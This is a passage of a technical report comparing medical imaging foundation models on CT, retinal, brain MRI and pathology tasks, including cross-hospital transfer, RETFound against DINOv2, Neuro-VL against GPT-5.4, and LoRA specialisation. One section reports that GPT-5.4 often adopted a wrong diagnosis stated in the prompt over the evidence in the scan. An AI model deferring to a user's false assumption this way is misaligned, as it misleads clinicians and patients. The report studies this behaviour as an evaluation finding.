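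In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) tested both models on scans from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital system, which contributed to neither training set. They used 9,097 chest scans without contrast, checked for 18 findings, and 14,290 abdominal scans with contrast, checked for 30.

CT-CLIP had an average AUROC of 72.7% across 18 findings on held-out scans from CT-RATE. Its average for the same findings was about 57% on the Penn chest scans, and it scored about 53% on the Penn abdominal scans, barely better than guessing. Merlin scored 65.6% on the Penn abdominal scans and about 61% on the chest scans. Merlin was therefore more accurate on the Penn chest scans than CT-CLIP, even though Merlin was trained on abdominal scans and CT-CLIP on chest scans. It did better on 11 of the 18 findings,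 with large leads on some, including pleural effusion (85.7% against 61.3%) and consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces (65.7% against 53.5%).

Part of the reason is that scans extend past the body region they target. An abdominal CT usually includes the bottom of the lungs and part of the heart, and Merlin's 30 standard findings include pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. Merlin scored 85.7% for pleural effusion on both kinds of Penn scan. A chest CT also tends to include the top of the abdomen. CT-CLIP's best results on the Penn abdominal scans were for findings high in the abdomen: fatty liver (62.6%, almost the same as Merlin's 62.9%), a shrunken pancreas, an enlarged spleen and hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. It did poorly on findings lower down, with 44.5% for appendicitis and 46.6% for bowel obstruction.

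Kenia, McNamara and Lotter (2026), in *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*, tried to make the same two models transfer better while keeping them frozen. TotalSegmentator outlines 44 structures on each scan, and the method averages the frozen model's features within each structure to get one embedding per structure. A small added network then adjusts each embedding based on the others. The network learns to match each structure to the sentences about it in the report, and the whole scan to the whole report. Training takes less than an hour once the features are stored.

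They trained this addition on one dataset and tested it on the other, using the seven findings that both datasets label. These are collapsed lung tissue, an enlarged heart, hiatal hernia, enlarged lymph nodes, pleural effusion, calcified arteries and calcified coronary arteries.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original model (AUROC, %) | With the addition (AUROC, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest (CT-RATE) | Chest (CT-RATE) | 78.5 | 80.2 |
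| Chest (CT-RATE) | Abdomen (Stanford) | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| Abdomen (Stanford) | Abdomen (Stanford) | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| Abdomen (Stanford) | Chest (CT-RATE) | 69.2 | 74.0 |

The addition helped most on body regions the model had not been trained on. The largest gain in the chest-to-abdomen test was for pleural effusion, from 58.4% to 76.9%, possibly because a lung looks similar on either kind of scan once the software has separated it from everything else. A version that separated the organs but handled each one independently did no better than the original CT-CLIP from chest to abdomen (57.0% against 58.2%), although it matched the full method from abdomen to chest. Organs also provide context for each other. Kenia and colleagues show two patients whose spleens look about the same size in cross-section, though only one has an enlarged spleen for their body. Only the version that compares organs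 classified the second patient correctly.

Even with the addition, neither model came close to performing as well as the local one. The chest-trained version was 17 points behind the abdomen-trained version on Stanford's abdominal scans, and the abdomen-trained version was 6 points behind on the chest scans. It is unclear why the gaps differ. Some of the Stanford averages are based on few cases, such as 49 patients with enlarged lymph nodes and 55 without calcified arteries.

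### Whether a new region or a new hospital does more harm

Kenia and colleagues' transfer test changes the region and the hospital together, so it can't show which of them lowered performance. The Penn scans can help separate the two because they include both regions from one hospital system. The table below averages the same seven findings in three settings. The home figure for Merlin comes from Kenia and colleagues, and every other figure is an average of the scores that Wu, Witschey and colleagues report for each finding.

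| Model | Home region, home hospital | Home region, Penn | Other region, Penn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CLIP (chest) | 79.0 | 59.0 | 55.8 |
| Merlin (abdomen) | 80.3 | 69.8 | 64.6 |

Moving to a new hospital lowered CT-CLIP's score by about 20 points and Merlin's by about 10. Moving from there to the other body region lowered them by about 3 and 5 more points, respectively. On this evidence, the change of hospital reduced performance more than the change of body region.

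This comparison may understate the effect of changing the body region. CT-CLIP was already at 59% on the Penn chest scans, so its score had little room to fall when the region changed too. Changing the region first might have accounted for more of the drop, but none of these datasets allows that test. The seven findings can also appear on both kinds of scan, which makes them the easiest cases for a change of region. The region matters most for diseases of organs the model has never seen, such as appendicitis for CT-CLIP, because the model could not have learned them. The liver-trained model in *ReVision3D* that missed most kidney lesions is a similar case.

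The labels also differed between the hospitals. Wu, Witschey and colleagues used rules to extract the Penn labels from reports, and errors in those labels would lower every model's score. But label errors can't fully explain why Merlin's AUROC for bowel obstruction was 86.7% at Stanford and 52.4% at Penn, because ACT, a newer model built by the same team, reached 84.9% on the same Penn scans with the same labels.

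ACT was trained on CT-RATE and Stanford's data, which together cover two body regions and two hospitals. Its average fell 6 points, from 74.9% on CT-RATE to 68.9% on the Penn chest scans, while CT-CLIP's fell about 16. This is encouraging for broad training, but ACT also differs from CT-CLIP in its network and training setup, and Wu, Witschey and colleagues say that their comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible. It also doesn't show whether the second region or the second hospital helped.

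*An Open Multi-Center Whole-Body FDG PET/CT Foundation Model for Tumor Segmentation* (2026) kept the body region fixed and varied the pretraining scans. It pretrained the same model on either 4,797 whole-body scans from several centres or the 814 of those scans that came from a single centre. After fine-tuning on all the labelled scans, the Dice score for tumours was 72.1 with the larger set and 66.8 with the smaller one. The larger set had about six times as many scans as well as more centres, so it is not clear how much of the 5-point gain came from the variety of centres.

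The hospital effect probably arises because models learn signs of where a scan came from. Wu, Witschey and colleagues cite two earlier X-ray studies. In one, pneumonia classifiers could identify the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases. In the other, the AUROC of a hip-fracture classifier fell from 78% to 52% after researchers matched patients with and without fractures on personal characteristics and on how the hospital had handled them. A model that relies on such signs does well at the hospital where it was trained, because sicker patients there tend to go through particular scanners or departments, but it does badly elsewhere. Training on more body regions won't prevent this by itself, since a whole-body model trained at one hospital could learn such signs for every organ.

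New hospitals also bring images of lower quality. In *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) added seven kinds of artificial fault, such as noise, blur and ghost copies of the head, to brain MRI scans of 95 patients from six centres in Nigeria. They measured how much each fault rearranged the patients' embeddings in five frozen models. Although the test used only brain scans, the most stable model was 3DINO, which was trained on about 100,000 scans of more than ten body regions, and the least stable was BrainIAC, which was trained only on brain MRI.

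However, the five models also differ in architecture, training method and amount of data, and not all the narrow ones did badly. NeuroVFM, trained on 5.24 million brain and other neurological scans, stayed stable under blur, ghosting and contrast changes but not under spikes from radio interference. Mielcarz and colleagues conclude that neither a large training set nor specialisation guarantees stability. Their study didn't test diagnosis, and stable embeddings don't guarantee correct diagnoses.

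### What a narrow model does with the wrong body part

A chest model given a knee X-ray will still produce a score for lung disease. In *A knee cannot have lung disease* (2022), the chest X-ray classifier CheXNet labelled a knee X-ray as showing lung disease. CheXNet has an output for each disease it learned but none for images that don't show a chest. It was trained only on chest images, so it was never penalised for giving confident answers about anything else.

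Zero-shot models have the same weakness because their probabilities depend only on the difference between two similarities. Suppose a chest scan has a similarity of 0.30 to "pleural effusion" and 0.28 to "no pleural effusion". The difference is 0.02, which gives a probability of 50.5% for effusion. A knee scan might have similarities of 0.05 and 0.03, both very low because neither phrase relates to knees, but the difference and the probability would be the same. The calculation discards the low similarities, which were the only sign that the scan was the wrong kind.

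Such mistakes can happen in ordinary hospital work, for example when a patient has X-rays of several body parts in one visit and staff or software attach the wrong label to an image. Busy departments can't check every image by hand before the AI software reads it. A safeguard that reads only the body-part label in the file fails in these cases because the label is wrong, so the check has to examine the image itself.

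Recognising a body part is much easier than recognising a disease. Singla and colleagues tested their four models on sorting X-rays into 13 categories, such as chest, pelvis, hand and knee, and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. With all the training labels, XR-0 scored 98.5, CXR-0 and DINOv2 97.9, and RadDINO 96.2. Training on more body regions mattered more when labels were scarce. With 1% of the labels, at most about 70 images, XR-0 scored 85.7 and CXR-0 74.5. So with a few thousand labelled images of other body parts, the developer of a chest model can build a reliable body-part check on top of it.

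*A knee cannot have lung disease* proposes in-distribution voting, a method for recognising images unlike those the classifier was trained for, so that it doesn't diagnose them. Any such check also rejects some valid images. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 X-rays to a chest model each month, 20 of them of the wrong body part, and the check has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. It would catch nearly all of the 20 but wrongly reject about 100 chest X-rays, which someone would have to review.

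In Kenia and colleagues' method, if TotalSegmentator finds none of its 44 structures on a scan, the scan's embedding becomes a row of zeros, every finding scores zero, and the software reports every finding as absent. This is harmless in a benchmark, but in a hospital, a clinician could not distinguish that report from one for a scan the software had analyzed and found healthy. A product would therefore need a separate output for scans it could not assess.

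Body-part checks catch only the most obvious mismatches. An abdominal scan that includes the lower lungs may pass a check designed to find lungs, and a chest scan from an unfamiliar hospital would pass a check for chest scans. CT-CLIP's results were close to chance for several findings on the 9,097 Penn chest scans, all of which would have passed a body-part check.

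## Organ specialists against general-purpose AI models

If DINOv2's lead on limb X-rays also holds for other kinds of image, developers may not need to pretrain models on medical images. Researchers have tested this idea most often on photographs of the retina, because these are easy to collect and many labelled sets are public.

### RETFound against DINOv2

The specialist in most of these tests is RETFound, which Yukun Zhou, Pearse Keane and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* (2023). They pretrained a network on 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, then continued its training by masked autoencoding on about 900,000 fundus photographs (colour pictures of the back of the eye) and about 730,000 OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina's layers, made with light). In their own tests, RETFound came first on various tasks, ahead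 of a network trained on 14 million labelled photographs.

In *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific ...*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RETFound and three sizes of DINOv2 on the same retinal images, following the recipe of the original RETFound paper. Some of RETFound's developers took part in the study. DINOv2 had been trained on about 100 times as many ordinary photographs as the network RETFound started from. The table gives the AUROC (%) on held-out images from each dataset.

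| Task | Dataset | Images | RETFound | Best DINOv2 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | APTOS-2019 | 3,662 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | MESSIDOR-2 | 1,744 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| Grading diabetic retinopathy | IDRiD | 516 | 82.3 | 85.0 |
| Grading glaucoma | Glaucoma Fundus | 1,544 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Grading glaucoma | PAPILA | 489 | 85.1 | 84.9 |
| Normal, cataract, glaucoma or other | Retina | 601 | 84.6 | 89.2 |
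| 39 diseases and conditions | JSIEC | 1,000 | 99.4 | 99.8 |

DINOv2 led on six of the seven datasets and tied on PAPILA. These results use the best of three DINOv2 sizes, which favours it slightly, but the largest size alone also led on six. The gap was wider in some tests on a dataset not used for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on APTOS-2019, DINOv2-large scored 81.7% on MESSIDOR-2 and RETFound scored 72.5%, although DINOv2 did not lead in every such test.

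Hou and colleagues report p-values of 0.007 or lower for the diabetic retinopathy results, but their method understates the uncertainty. They drew 100 random samples, each with a fifth of the test images, and divided the spread of the 100 scores by ten. This gives the uncertainty in the average of the 100 draws, which shrinks with every extra draw even though the test has no more patients. IDRiD has only 103 test images, so each draw had about 21 images across five grades of disease. The published intervals imply an ordinary standard error of about 3 points for one model on the full IDRiD test, which is more than DINOv2's lead of 2.7. DINOv2's consistent lead across datasets is better evidence for it than any of the p-values.

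### Predicting disease outside the eye

RETFound outperformed the general-purpose models at predicting disease outside the eye. Hou and colleagues used retinal photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London to predict who would have heart failure, a heart attack or a stroke within three years. They had 4,055 patients with heart failure, 1,403 with heart attacks and 1,263 with strokes, and the same number of controls for each. They then ran the models on 154 to 248 patients per disease, again with equal numbers of controls, from UK Biobank, a large British research database.

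The controls were younger than the patients. At Moorfields, patients who developed heart failure averaged 76 years old and their controls 66, so a model could do well by estimating age from the photograph. If ages follow a bell curve in each group, the published averages and spreads can be used to estimate how well age alone would separate patients from controls. The table compares that estimate with the models' AUROC (%).

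| Disease within three years | RETFound, Moorfields | Best DINOv2, Moorfields | Age alone, Moorfields | RETFound, UK Biobank | Age alone, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 79.6 | 77.1 | 72 | 67.4 | 68 |
| Heart attack | 73.2 | 71.1 | 62 | 59.4 | 63 |
| Stroke | 75.4 | 71.4 | 69 | 58.6 | 65 |

At Moorfields, RETFound and DINOv2 both did better than age alone would. On UK Biobank, ranking people by age would have worked about as well as RETFound for heart failure and better for the other two diseases. RETFound still beat DINOv2 there, but this may be partly because it estimates age better. Hou and colleagues suggest instead that RETFound learned the fine detail of the retina's blood vessels through masked autoencoding. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

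RETFound may also have had an advantage at Moorfields because its pretraining photographs came from the same patient database as these tests. The drop on UK Biobank is consistent with the hospital effects that Wu, Witschey and colleagues found on CT.

### Why a later test favoured RETFound

Later in 2025, *Generalist versus Specialist Vision Foundation Models for Ocular Disease and Oculomics* (Zhou, Nderitu and colleagues) compared two versions of RETFound with newer general-purpose models. RETFound-MAE uses masked autoencoding, like the original. For RETFound-DINOv2, the developers started with the weights of DINOv2-large and continued training on the same 904,000 retinal photographs. The general-purpose models were four sizes of DINOv2 and five of its successor, DINOv3, which was trained on about 1.7 billion photographs.

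The test had ten tasks: six of the eye datasets above, the three diseases outside the eye, and Parkinson's disease. The next table gives the average AUROC (%) for the best model of each kind. The last column covers only Parkinson's and the other three diseases outside the eye.

| Model | Fine-tuned, all labels | Fine-tuned, 10% of labels | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned, UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
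| RETFound-DINOv2 | 83.0 | 72.0 | 78.7 | 59.9 |
| DINOv3-large | 81.6 | 72.8 | 77.8 | 54.9 |
| RETFound-MAE | 80.9 | 70.1 | 76.1 | 57.1 |
| DINOv2-giant | 80.0 | 70.5 | 77.6 | 56.0 |

Part of the disagreement with Hou and colleagues comes from the version of RETFound tested. RETFound-DINOv2 beat DINOv3-large by 1.4 points with all the labels, but RETFound-MAE, which is closer to the model in the earlier paper, trailed DINOv3-large. Zhou and colleagues chose the size of each general-purpose model that scored best on these same tasks, which gave those models a slight advantage and makes RETFound-DINOv2's lead more convincing.

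The training settings probably explain another part. DINOv2-large beat the original RETFound on most eye tasks in the earlier paper and averaged about 83% there on the nine tasks the two papers share. Here it averaged only 73.1% after fine-tuning. The Parkinson's disease task can't explain the drop, because even a score of 50% on it would have lowered the average only to about 80%. DINOv2-large also did worse after fine-tuning than with its weights frozen (74.6%), which suggests the settings suited it badly. Zhou and colleagues trained for half as many rounds as Hou and colleagues, with a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) a tenth as large. Neither paper tested whether these choices caused the difference. If they did, the scores for the other general-purpose models may also be too low.

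DINOv3-large was slightly ahead of RETFound-DINOv2 when both had 10% of the labels, although the toy model of pooling suggests that RETFound's lead should grow as labels become fewer. In the earlier paper, DINOv2 kept its lead on most eye tasks with 10% of the labels, and RETFound kept its lead on diseases outside the eye.

### How much the retinal images add

Comparing RETFound with DINOv2 changes two things at once, the training images and the learning method. *Benchmarking Ophthalmology Foundation Models for Clinically Significant Age Macular Degeneration Detection* (2025), from researchers at the Technion in Israel, includes a more closely matched comparison. The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained models on about 56,000 photographs from a US study to recognise intermediate or late macular degeneration, which destroys central vision. They tested the models on held-out photographs from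 that study and on six other datasets from the US, Brazil, Israel, India and China.

Across the seven test sets, a network with no pretraining had an average AUROC of 80.2%, and one pretrained by masked autoencoding on ordinary photographs averaged 81.8%. RETFound, which uses the same method and network size but also trained on 904,170 retinal photographs, averaged 87.9%, so the retinal photographs seem to add about 6 points. Two other models gained as much without retinal photographs, by learning from more ordinary photographs with a different pretraining method. DINOv2 averaged 88.8%, and iBOT, which uses a related method, averaged 89.0%.

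The paper counts general-purpose models as best on five of the six outside datasets. The count should be four, because RETFound has the highest score in the paper on one of those five. iBOT's lead of about 1 point over RETFound is also small compared with the spread in individual scores.

Changing the labelled data had a larger effect. The Technion researchers retrained iBOT on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The average rose to 92.9%. DeepSeeNet, an older system built for this one disease, averaged 84.5%, lower than DINOv2, iBOT and both retinal models after fine-tuning.

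Masked autoencoding may also make a specialist model too narrow. In *When Specialization Helps (and Hurts)*, Pulvirenti, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) took models trained on fundus photographs and fine-tuned them for angiography, in which doctors inject a dye and photograph it as it flows through the eye's vessels. Retinal models trained with DINOv2's method or with token reconstruction transferred better than general-purpose models, but those trained with masked autoencoding did not.

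Zhou and colleagues found a possible reason when they ran 250 retinal photographs through their models. RETFound-MAE gave the photographs nearly identical embeddings, with an average similarity of 0.975 on a scale where 1 means identical. The average for RETFound-DINOv2 was 0.798. More similar embeddings make it harder for a classifier to tell photographs apart, which fits the frozen-encoder scores, where RETFound-DINOv2 came first and RETFound-MAE last.

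### Small general-purpose models and a larger benchmark

A general-purpose model much smaller than RETFound, which has 303 million weights, may do nearly as well. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, compared RETFound with networks of 23 to 87 million weights, pretrained on ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned every layer of each network on four tasks and measured accuracy, the percentage of images put in the right category.

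| Task | Images | Best small general-purpose model | Best RETFound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight categories on OCT | 24,000 | 97.96 | 97.29 |
| Diabetic macular edema (swelling), three grades | 2,264 | 99.24 | 99.06 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 143,669 | 69.61 | 71.15 |
| Glaucoma, three categories | 114,381 | 93.19 | 92.57 |

RETFound was more accurate only on diabetic retinopathy, the hardest of the four tasks. The 0.18-point gap on macular edema amounts to one image in about 550, so it means very little. The ranking also depends on the measure. RETFound had the higher AUROC for glaucoma (98.3% against 98.1%), and the small model had a slightly higher F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, for diabetic retinopathy. Isztl and colleagues picked the best of 100 training rounds for each model using the same images on which they reported its results, so every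 score is somewhat too high and small gaps are less trustworthy.

Zoellin, Merk and György (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology*, ran a much broader test, with 34 encoders on 39 eye tasks from 21 public datasets. They repeated each experiment three times and tuned the learning rate for each encoder. Encoders pretrained on retinal images had no consistent advantage. Virchow, which was pretrained on pathology slides and no eye images, had the best average rank after fine-tuning. Zoellin and colleagues speculate that training on slides helps a model detect small abnormal patterns, vessels and fine textures at several scales, all of which matter in the retina.

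However, three of the top five encoders were retinal models: RetiZero, UrFound and DINORET, which Zoellin and Merk had helped to develop. Retinal models had no advantage on average partly because some were weak, such as the version of RETFound trained only on OCT scans. A hospital choosing one model would ignore the weak ones, so the best scores matter more to it than the average. But no encoder was reliably best. Virchow's average rank was 10.4 out of 34, and it was among the worst on some tasks.

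With frozen encoders, Virchow fell from first to 12th and UrFound rose to first. The rankings from frozen and fine-tuned tests had a correlation of only about 0.6, where 1 means the same order, so testing only frozen encoders could easily lead to a different recommendation than fine-tuning them. Zoellin and colleagues also found that the largest encoders' performance dropped the most when the learning rate was wrong. This makes it more plausible that using a single training recipe held back some of the large models in the test by Zhou and colleagues.

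### Neuro-VL and the brain

General-purpose models have much less data to learn from when the images are brain scans. Hospitals keep most scans private, and one examination can contain hundreds of slices from several types of scan. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist model, Neuro-VL. The University of Michigan trained it on nearly a million MRI and CT examinations of about 450,000 patients from its own hospitals, with each examination paired with a radiologist's report.

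Neuro-VL was built in two stages. In the first, an image encoder learned to match examinations to the findings and summaries in their reports. In the second, the encoder was connected to Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, and the combination was trained on 740,000 question-and-answer examples that OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote from the radiologists' reports. Later training added 230,000 examples that compared a new scan with an old one.

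The main test had 31,975 multiple-choice or similar questions about where an abnormality was, what it looked like or what disease it was. The scans came from Michigan and from 24 public datasets. Zhao and colleagues sorted the datasets into seven groups and scored the models separately on 17 combinations of group and question type. They compared Neuro-VL with GPT-5.4, Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, and NeuroVFM, an earlier brain-specific model from their own lab.

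| Compared with | Combinations that Neuro-VL won, out of 17 | Average lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 15.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 16 | 16.9 |
| NeuroVFM | 17 | 23.0 |

On these averages, NeuroVFM also trailed GPT-5.4 by 7.1 points and Gemma 4 by 6.1, so its training on 5.24 million scans was not enough to beat either general-purpose model. Neuro-VL was trained on more scans, but it also had a language model and training in answering questions, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test which of these mattered most. The lab had earlier reported that models trained on hospital data, including NeuroVFM, could beat leading general-purpose models at sorting examinations by urgency, so NeuroVFM may be better at that than at answering questions.

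Neuro-VL answered 89.2% of questions about children's scans correctly, against 61.8% for GPT-5.4 and 65.1% for Gemma 4. Its lead was smaller in comparing two scans of one patient, where it correctly described how findings had changed in 87.5% of cases, against 81.6% for GPT-5.4. For written reports on single examinations, Neuro-VL won 2.4 comparisons for each one it lost to GPT-5.4, as judged by another language model. For reports that compared two scans, it won 1.4 for each loss.

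The results call for caution because Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. Two of the seven groups came from Michigan, where familiar scanners and reporting habits gave Neuro-VL an advantage. Zhao and colleagues also took many of the test answers from radiologists' reports, as they had for the training examples, which may have favoured a model trained on similar questions. These advantages are unlikely to explain the whole lead, given the scans from 24 outside datasets and 21 countries. GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's strongest model when the paper appeared in November 2026, so the gap to newer models could be smaller.

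### Misleading prompts

Doctors usually order a scan with a diagnosis in mind, and some of those diagnoses are wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when the prompt includes such a diagnosis, using 246 brain MRI examinations of patients with a glioma (a type of brain tumour) or an infarct (tissue killed by a stroke).

| Diagnosis in the prompt | Neuro-VL correct (%) | GPT-5.4 correct (%) |
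|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.1 | 99.6 |
| Wrong | 90.2 | 44.5 |

A program that ignored the scan and repeated the diagnosis in the prompt would score 100% in the first row and 0% in the second. GPT-5.4's score fell by more than half from the first row to the second, so much of its 99.6% probably came from the prompt rather than the scan. Neuro-VL scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 when the prompt was right because it sometimes rejected a correct diagnosis.

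From these figures, GPT-5.4 would be correct more often than Neuro-VL overall only if more than about 91% of the doctors' initial diagnoses in the prompts were correct. Doctors that accurate would hardly need the model. A second opinion is most useful when the first one is wrong, and in those cases Neuro-VL was correct twice as often as GPT-5.4.

The models differed in a similar way on 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal. When asked a neutral question, GPT-5.4 reported no serious abnormality 87.7% of the time. This fell to 64.1% when the question assumed there was an abnormality, and to 51.4% when it also named a location. Neuro-VL stayed between 95% and 98% in all three cases.

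This resistance may have little to do with the model's focus on the brain. Zhao and colleagues included training examples in which the question was based on a false assumption and the answer corrected it. Developers could train a general-purpose model the same way, but the test doesn't show how well it would then resist false assumptions.

### Medical and general models from the same family

Many of the differences above could come from network design. Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* by comparing general and medical models from the same family, such as Google's Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a version trained further on medical data. Their benchmark covers 18 models that accept both images and text, and 12 public datasets from radiology, pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology. They call the medical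 models "specialists", but most were trained on data from many parts of the body, so they are generalist medical models as this report uses the term.

Without further training, the medical models did better than the general-purpose models on some datasets with familiar types of image, but not consistently. Zhong and colleagues then adapted the general-purpose models with little compute, by training a small classifier on frozen embeddings or by adjusting a small part of the network. The adapted models often matched or beat the strongest unadapted medical models.

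This comparison is uneven because a hospital that can adapt a general-purpose model can adapt a medical one too. It tests whether light training can replace medical pretraining, but it doesn't show that medical pretraining is useless. Zhong and colleagues adapted both kinds of model for tests on rare image types or mixed collections that the medical models had not been trained on, and the general-purpose models often did as well or better. Like the RETFound-MAE result on angiography, this suggests that medical pretraining can quickly stop helping when the type of image changes.

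Zhong and colleagues also tried letting several copies of a model discuss each case before answering. This made little difference to the gap between medical and general-purpose models. The medical models gained little, and they note that these models are usually small and not trained for long chains of reasoning.

### Gemini on easy and hard images

Drawing outlines is a difficult test for a general-purpose model because it has to place a boundary accurately, not just name a disease. Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, asked Google's Gemini to outline polyps in images from inside the bowel, blood vessels in retinal photographs and tumours in breast ultrasound. Gemini had no training for these tasks and produced each outline with its image generator from a one-sentence request. The specialists were three networks, each trained for one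 of the tasks.

For each task, Zhang, Chen and Zhou ran the specialist model on the whole test set. They then compared the models only on the 5% of images where the specialist had its highest Dice scores, which they called easy, and the 5% where it had its lowest, which they called hard.

| Task | Specialist, easy | Gemini, easy | Specialist, hard | Gemini, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel polyps | 97.4 | 87.7 | 4.3 | 23.6 |
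| Retinal vessels | 91.5 | 62.4 | 58.7 | 28.3 |
| Breast tumours | 95.2 | 70.5 | 3.1 | 21.1 |

Zhang, Chen and Zhou take the polyp and breast results as a sign that Gemini is more robust on difficult images. But they chose those images based on the specialist's errors, which favours Gemini. Suppose two programs each fail on 5% of images, and their failures are unrelated. On the images where program A fails, program B succeeds 95% of the time, so B looks far more robust even though the two are equally good. The easy images favour the specialist, because they are the ones it handled best.

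A fair test would choose hard images by some other rule, such as disagreement between radiologists, or give scores for the whole test set. The paper does neither, so it doesn't show which model is better overall for polyps or breast tumours. Gemini's score of 23.6 on hard polyps is also far too low to be useful. The retinal vessel result is much stronger evidence, because the specialist scored 30 points higher even on the images where it did worst.

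The polyp and breast results show that the two models don't always fail on the same images. A hospital could have the general-purpose model check the specialist, but it would need a way to recognise the specialist's failures without an expert's outline. Gemini also drew some fine retinal vessels that were missing from the reference outlines but became visible when the researchers increased the contrast, so some of its apparent errors were probably errors in the reference.

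### The arguments for each kind of model

The best argument for specialist models is that their developers can train them on private data. Zhao and colleagues argue that companies such as OpenAI can't easily acquire medical expertise because hospitals don't publish their scans. Neuro-VL's results are the best evidence for this, since its lead over GPT-5.4 was largest where few public examples are likely to exist, as with children's brains. Harrison.ai also argues for models built for medical imaging, but it sells such models, so its comparisons deserve more scrutiny than those from universities.

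The best argument for general-purpose models is that they improve for every organ at once, without any work by the hospital or the medical developer. NeuroVFM, which was trained on millions of brain scans, did worse than GPT-5.4, and DINOv3 beat the masked-autoencoding version of RETFound without training on a purpose-built collection of retinal images. A specialist model can fall behind in this way within two or three years of its release. OpenAI, Google and Meta stand to benefit from this argument, but university and hospital researchers ran all the comparisons described here.

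Much of the disagreement is about how much a developer gains by adding organ-specific data to the latest general-purpose model. Specialist models can also build on general-purpose ones, as RETFound-DINOv2 did by starting from Meta's weights and Neuro-VL did by using a language model from Alibaba. On the retina, the gain from the extra data was small. RETFound-DINOv2 beat DINOv3-large by 1.4 points, and small general-purpose models came within about 2 points of RETFound on every task that Isztl and colleagues tested. On the brain, Neuro-VL's lead was about 16 points. Brain scans are three-dimensional and mostly private, while retinal images are flat colour photographs with many public examples, so general-purpose models probably have more left to learn about the brain.

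## Broad models that are then specialised to one organ

Two pathology projects measured how much a broad model gains from extra training on one organ. Both started from Virchow2, a pan-cancer model (one trained on tissue slides of many cancers). BRAVE's developers trained it further on breast tissue. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, trained it further on lung tissue to make PulmoFoundation. The same laboratory at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology led both projects and used almost the same method, so the agreement between their results is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be.

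### The three training stages

The first stage is broad pretraining. Virchow2 is a network of 632 million weights, trained without labels on 3.1 million slides. A scanned slide can be more than 100,000 pixels wide, so the network works on small tiles and turns each one into an embedding.

The second stage is continued pretraining on unlabelled tiles from only one organ. BRAVE was trained on 113 million tiles from 57,271 breast slides, and Guo and colleagues' model on 88 million tiles from 39,503 lung slides, each for about three passes through the tiles. The method, DINO, gives different views of the same tile to two copies of the network, called the student and the teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output. After each step, the teacher's weights move 0.05% of the way towards the student's, which keeps the target stable.

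Only a small part of the network changes during this stage. The developers froze Virchow2's weights and added a small trainable correction to some of the large weight matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. If W is one of the original matrices, the network now uses

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where A and B are narrow matrices, r is their shared width (8 in both projects) and α is a scaling factor (16 in both). A matrix of 1,280 by 1,280 has about 1.6 million weights. Its correction needs 8 × 1,280 weights for A and the same number for B, or 20,480 in total, which is 80 times fewer. Both projects report about 2 million trainable weights, 0.3% of the network. This limits how far the model can drift from its broad starting point, much as the best mix in the toy model of pooling keeps some weight on the other organs.

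In the third stage, developers freeze the specialised encoder and train a small head for each task. The head gives every tile from a patient an attention weight, averages the tiles' embeddings using those weights, and classifies the result. If 40 of a patient's 3,000 tiles contain tumour, the head can learn to give those 40 most of the weight. Training needs only one label per patient, so nobody has to outline the tumour.

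### BRAVE on breast tissue

*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* compared BRAVE with four pan-cancer models, Virchow2, UNI, CONCH and PLIP, on 30 classification tasks across 75 patient cohorts. Every model had the same type of head. BRAVE's mean rank among the five models was 1.43, against 2.57 for Virchow2. The result was similar on cohorts from the hospitals where the heads were trained (1.44 against 2.79) and on outside cohorts (1.42 against 2.36). The score tables list only 64 cohorts, all retrospective, and the missing 11 may be the prospective cohorts.

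Mean rank doesn't reflect the size of a win. On one cohort, BRAVE scored 82.3% and Virchow2 82.2% at predicting the status of a hormone receptor, and that improves BRAVE's mean rank as much as a 10-point win would. Across 62 of the cohorts in the score tables, BRAVE's AUROC was higher than Virchow2's by a mean of 1.8 points and a median of 1.0. BRAVE won on 49 of these cohorts, tied on three and lost on ten.

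The next table groups the tasks by clinical purpose and gives the average AUROC (%). Biomarkers are proteins or gene changes that help doctors choose a treatment.

| Purpose | Virchow2 | Best of the other three | BRAVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from a biopsy | 95.1 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| Biomarkers and treatment response from a biopsy | 81.1 | 79.7 | 82.2 |
| Diagnosis during surgery | 95.2 | 95.8 | 96.4 |
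| Decisions on how much tissue to remove | 91.6 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
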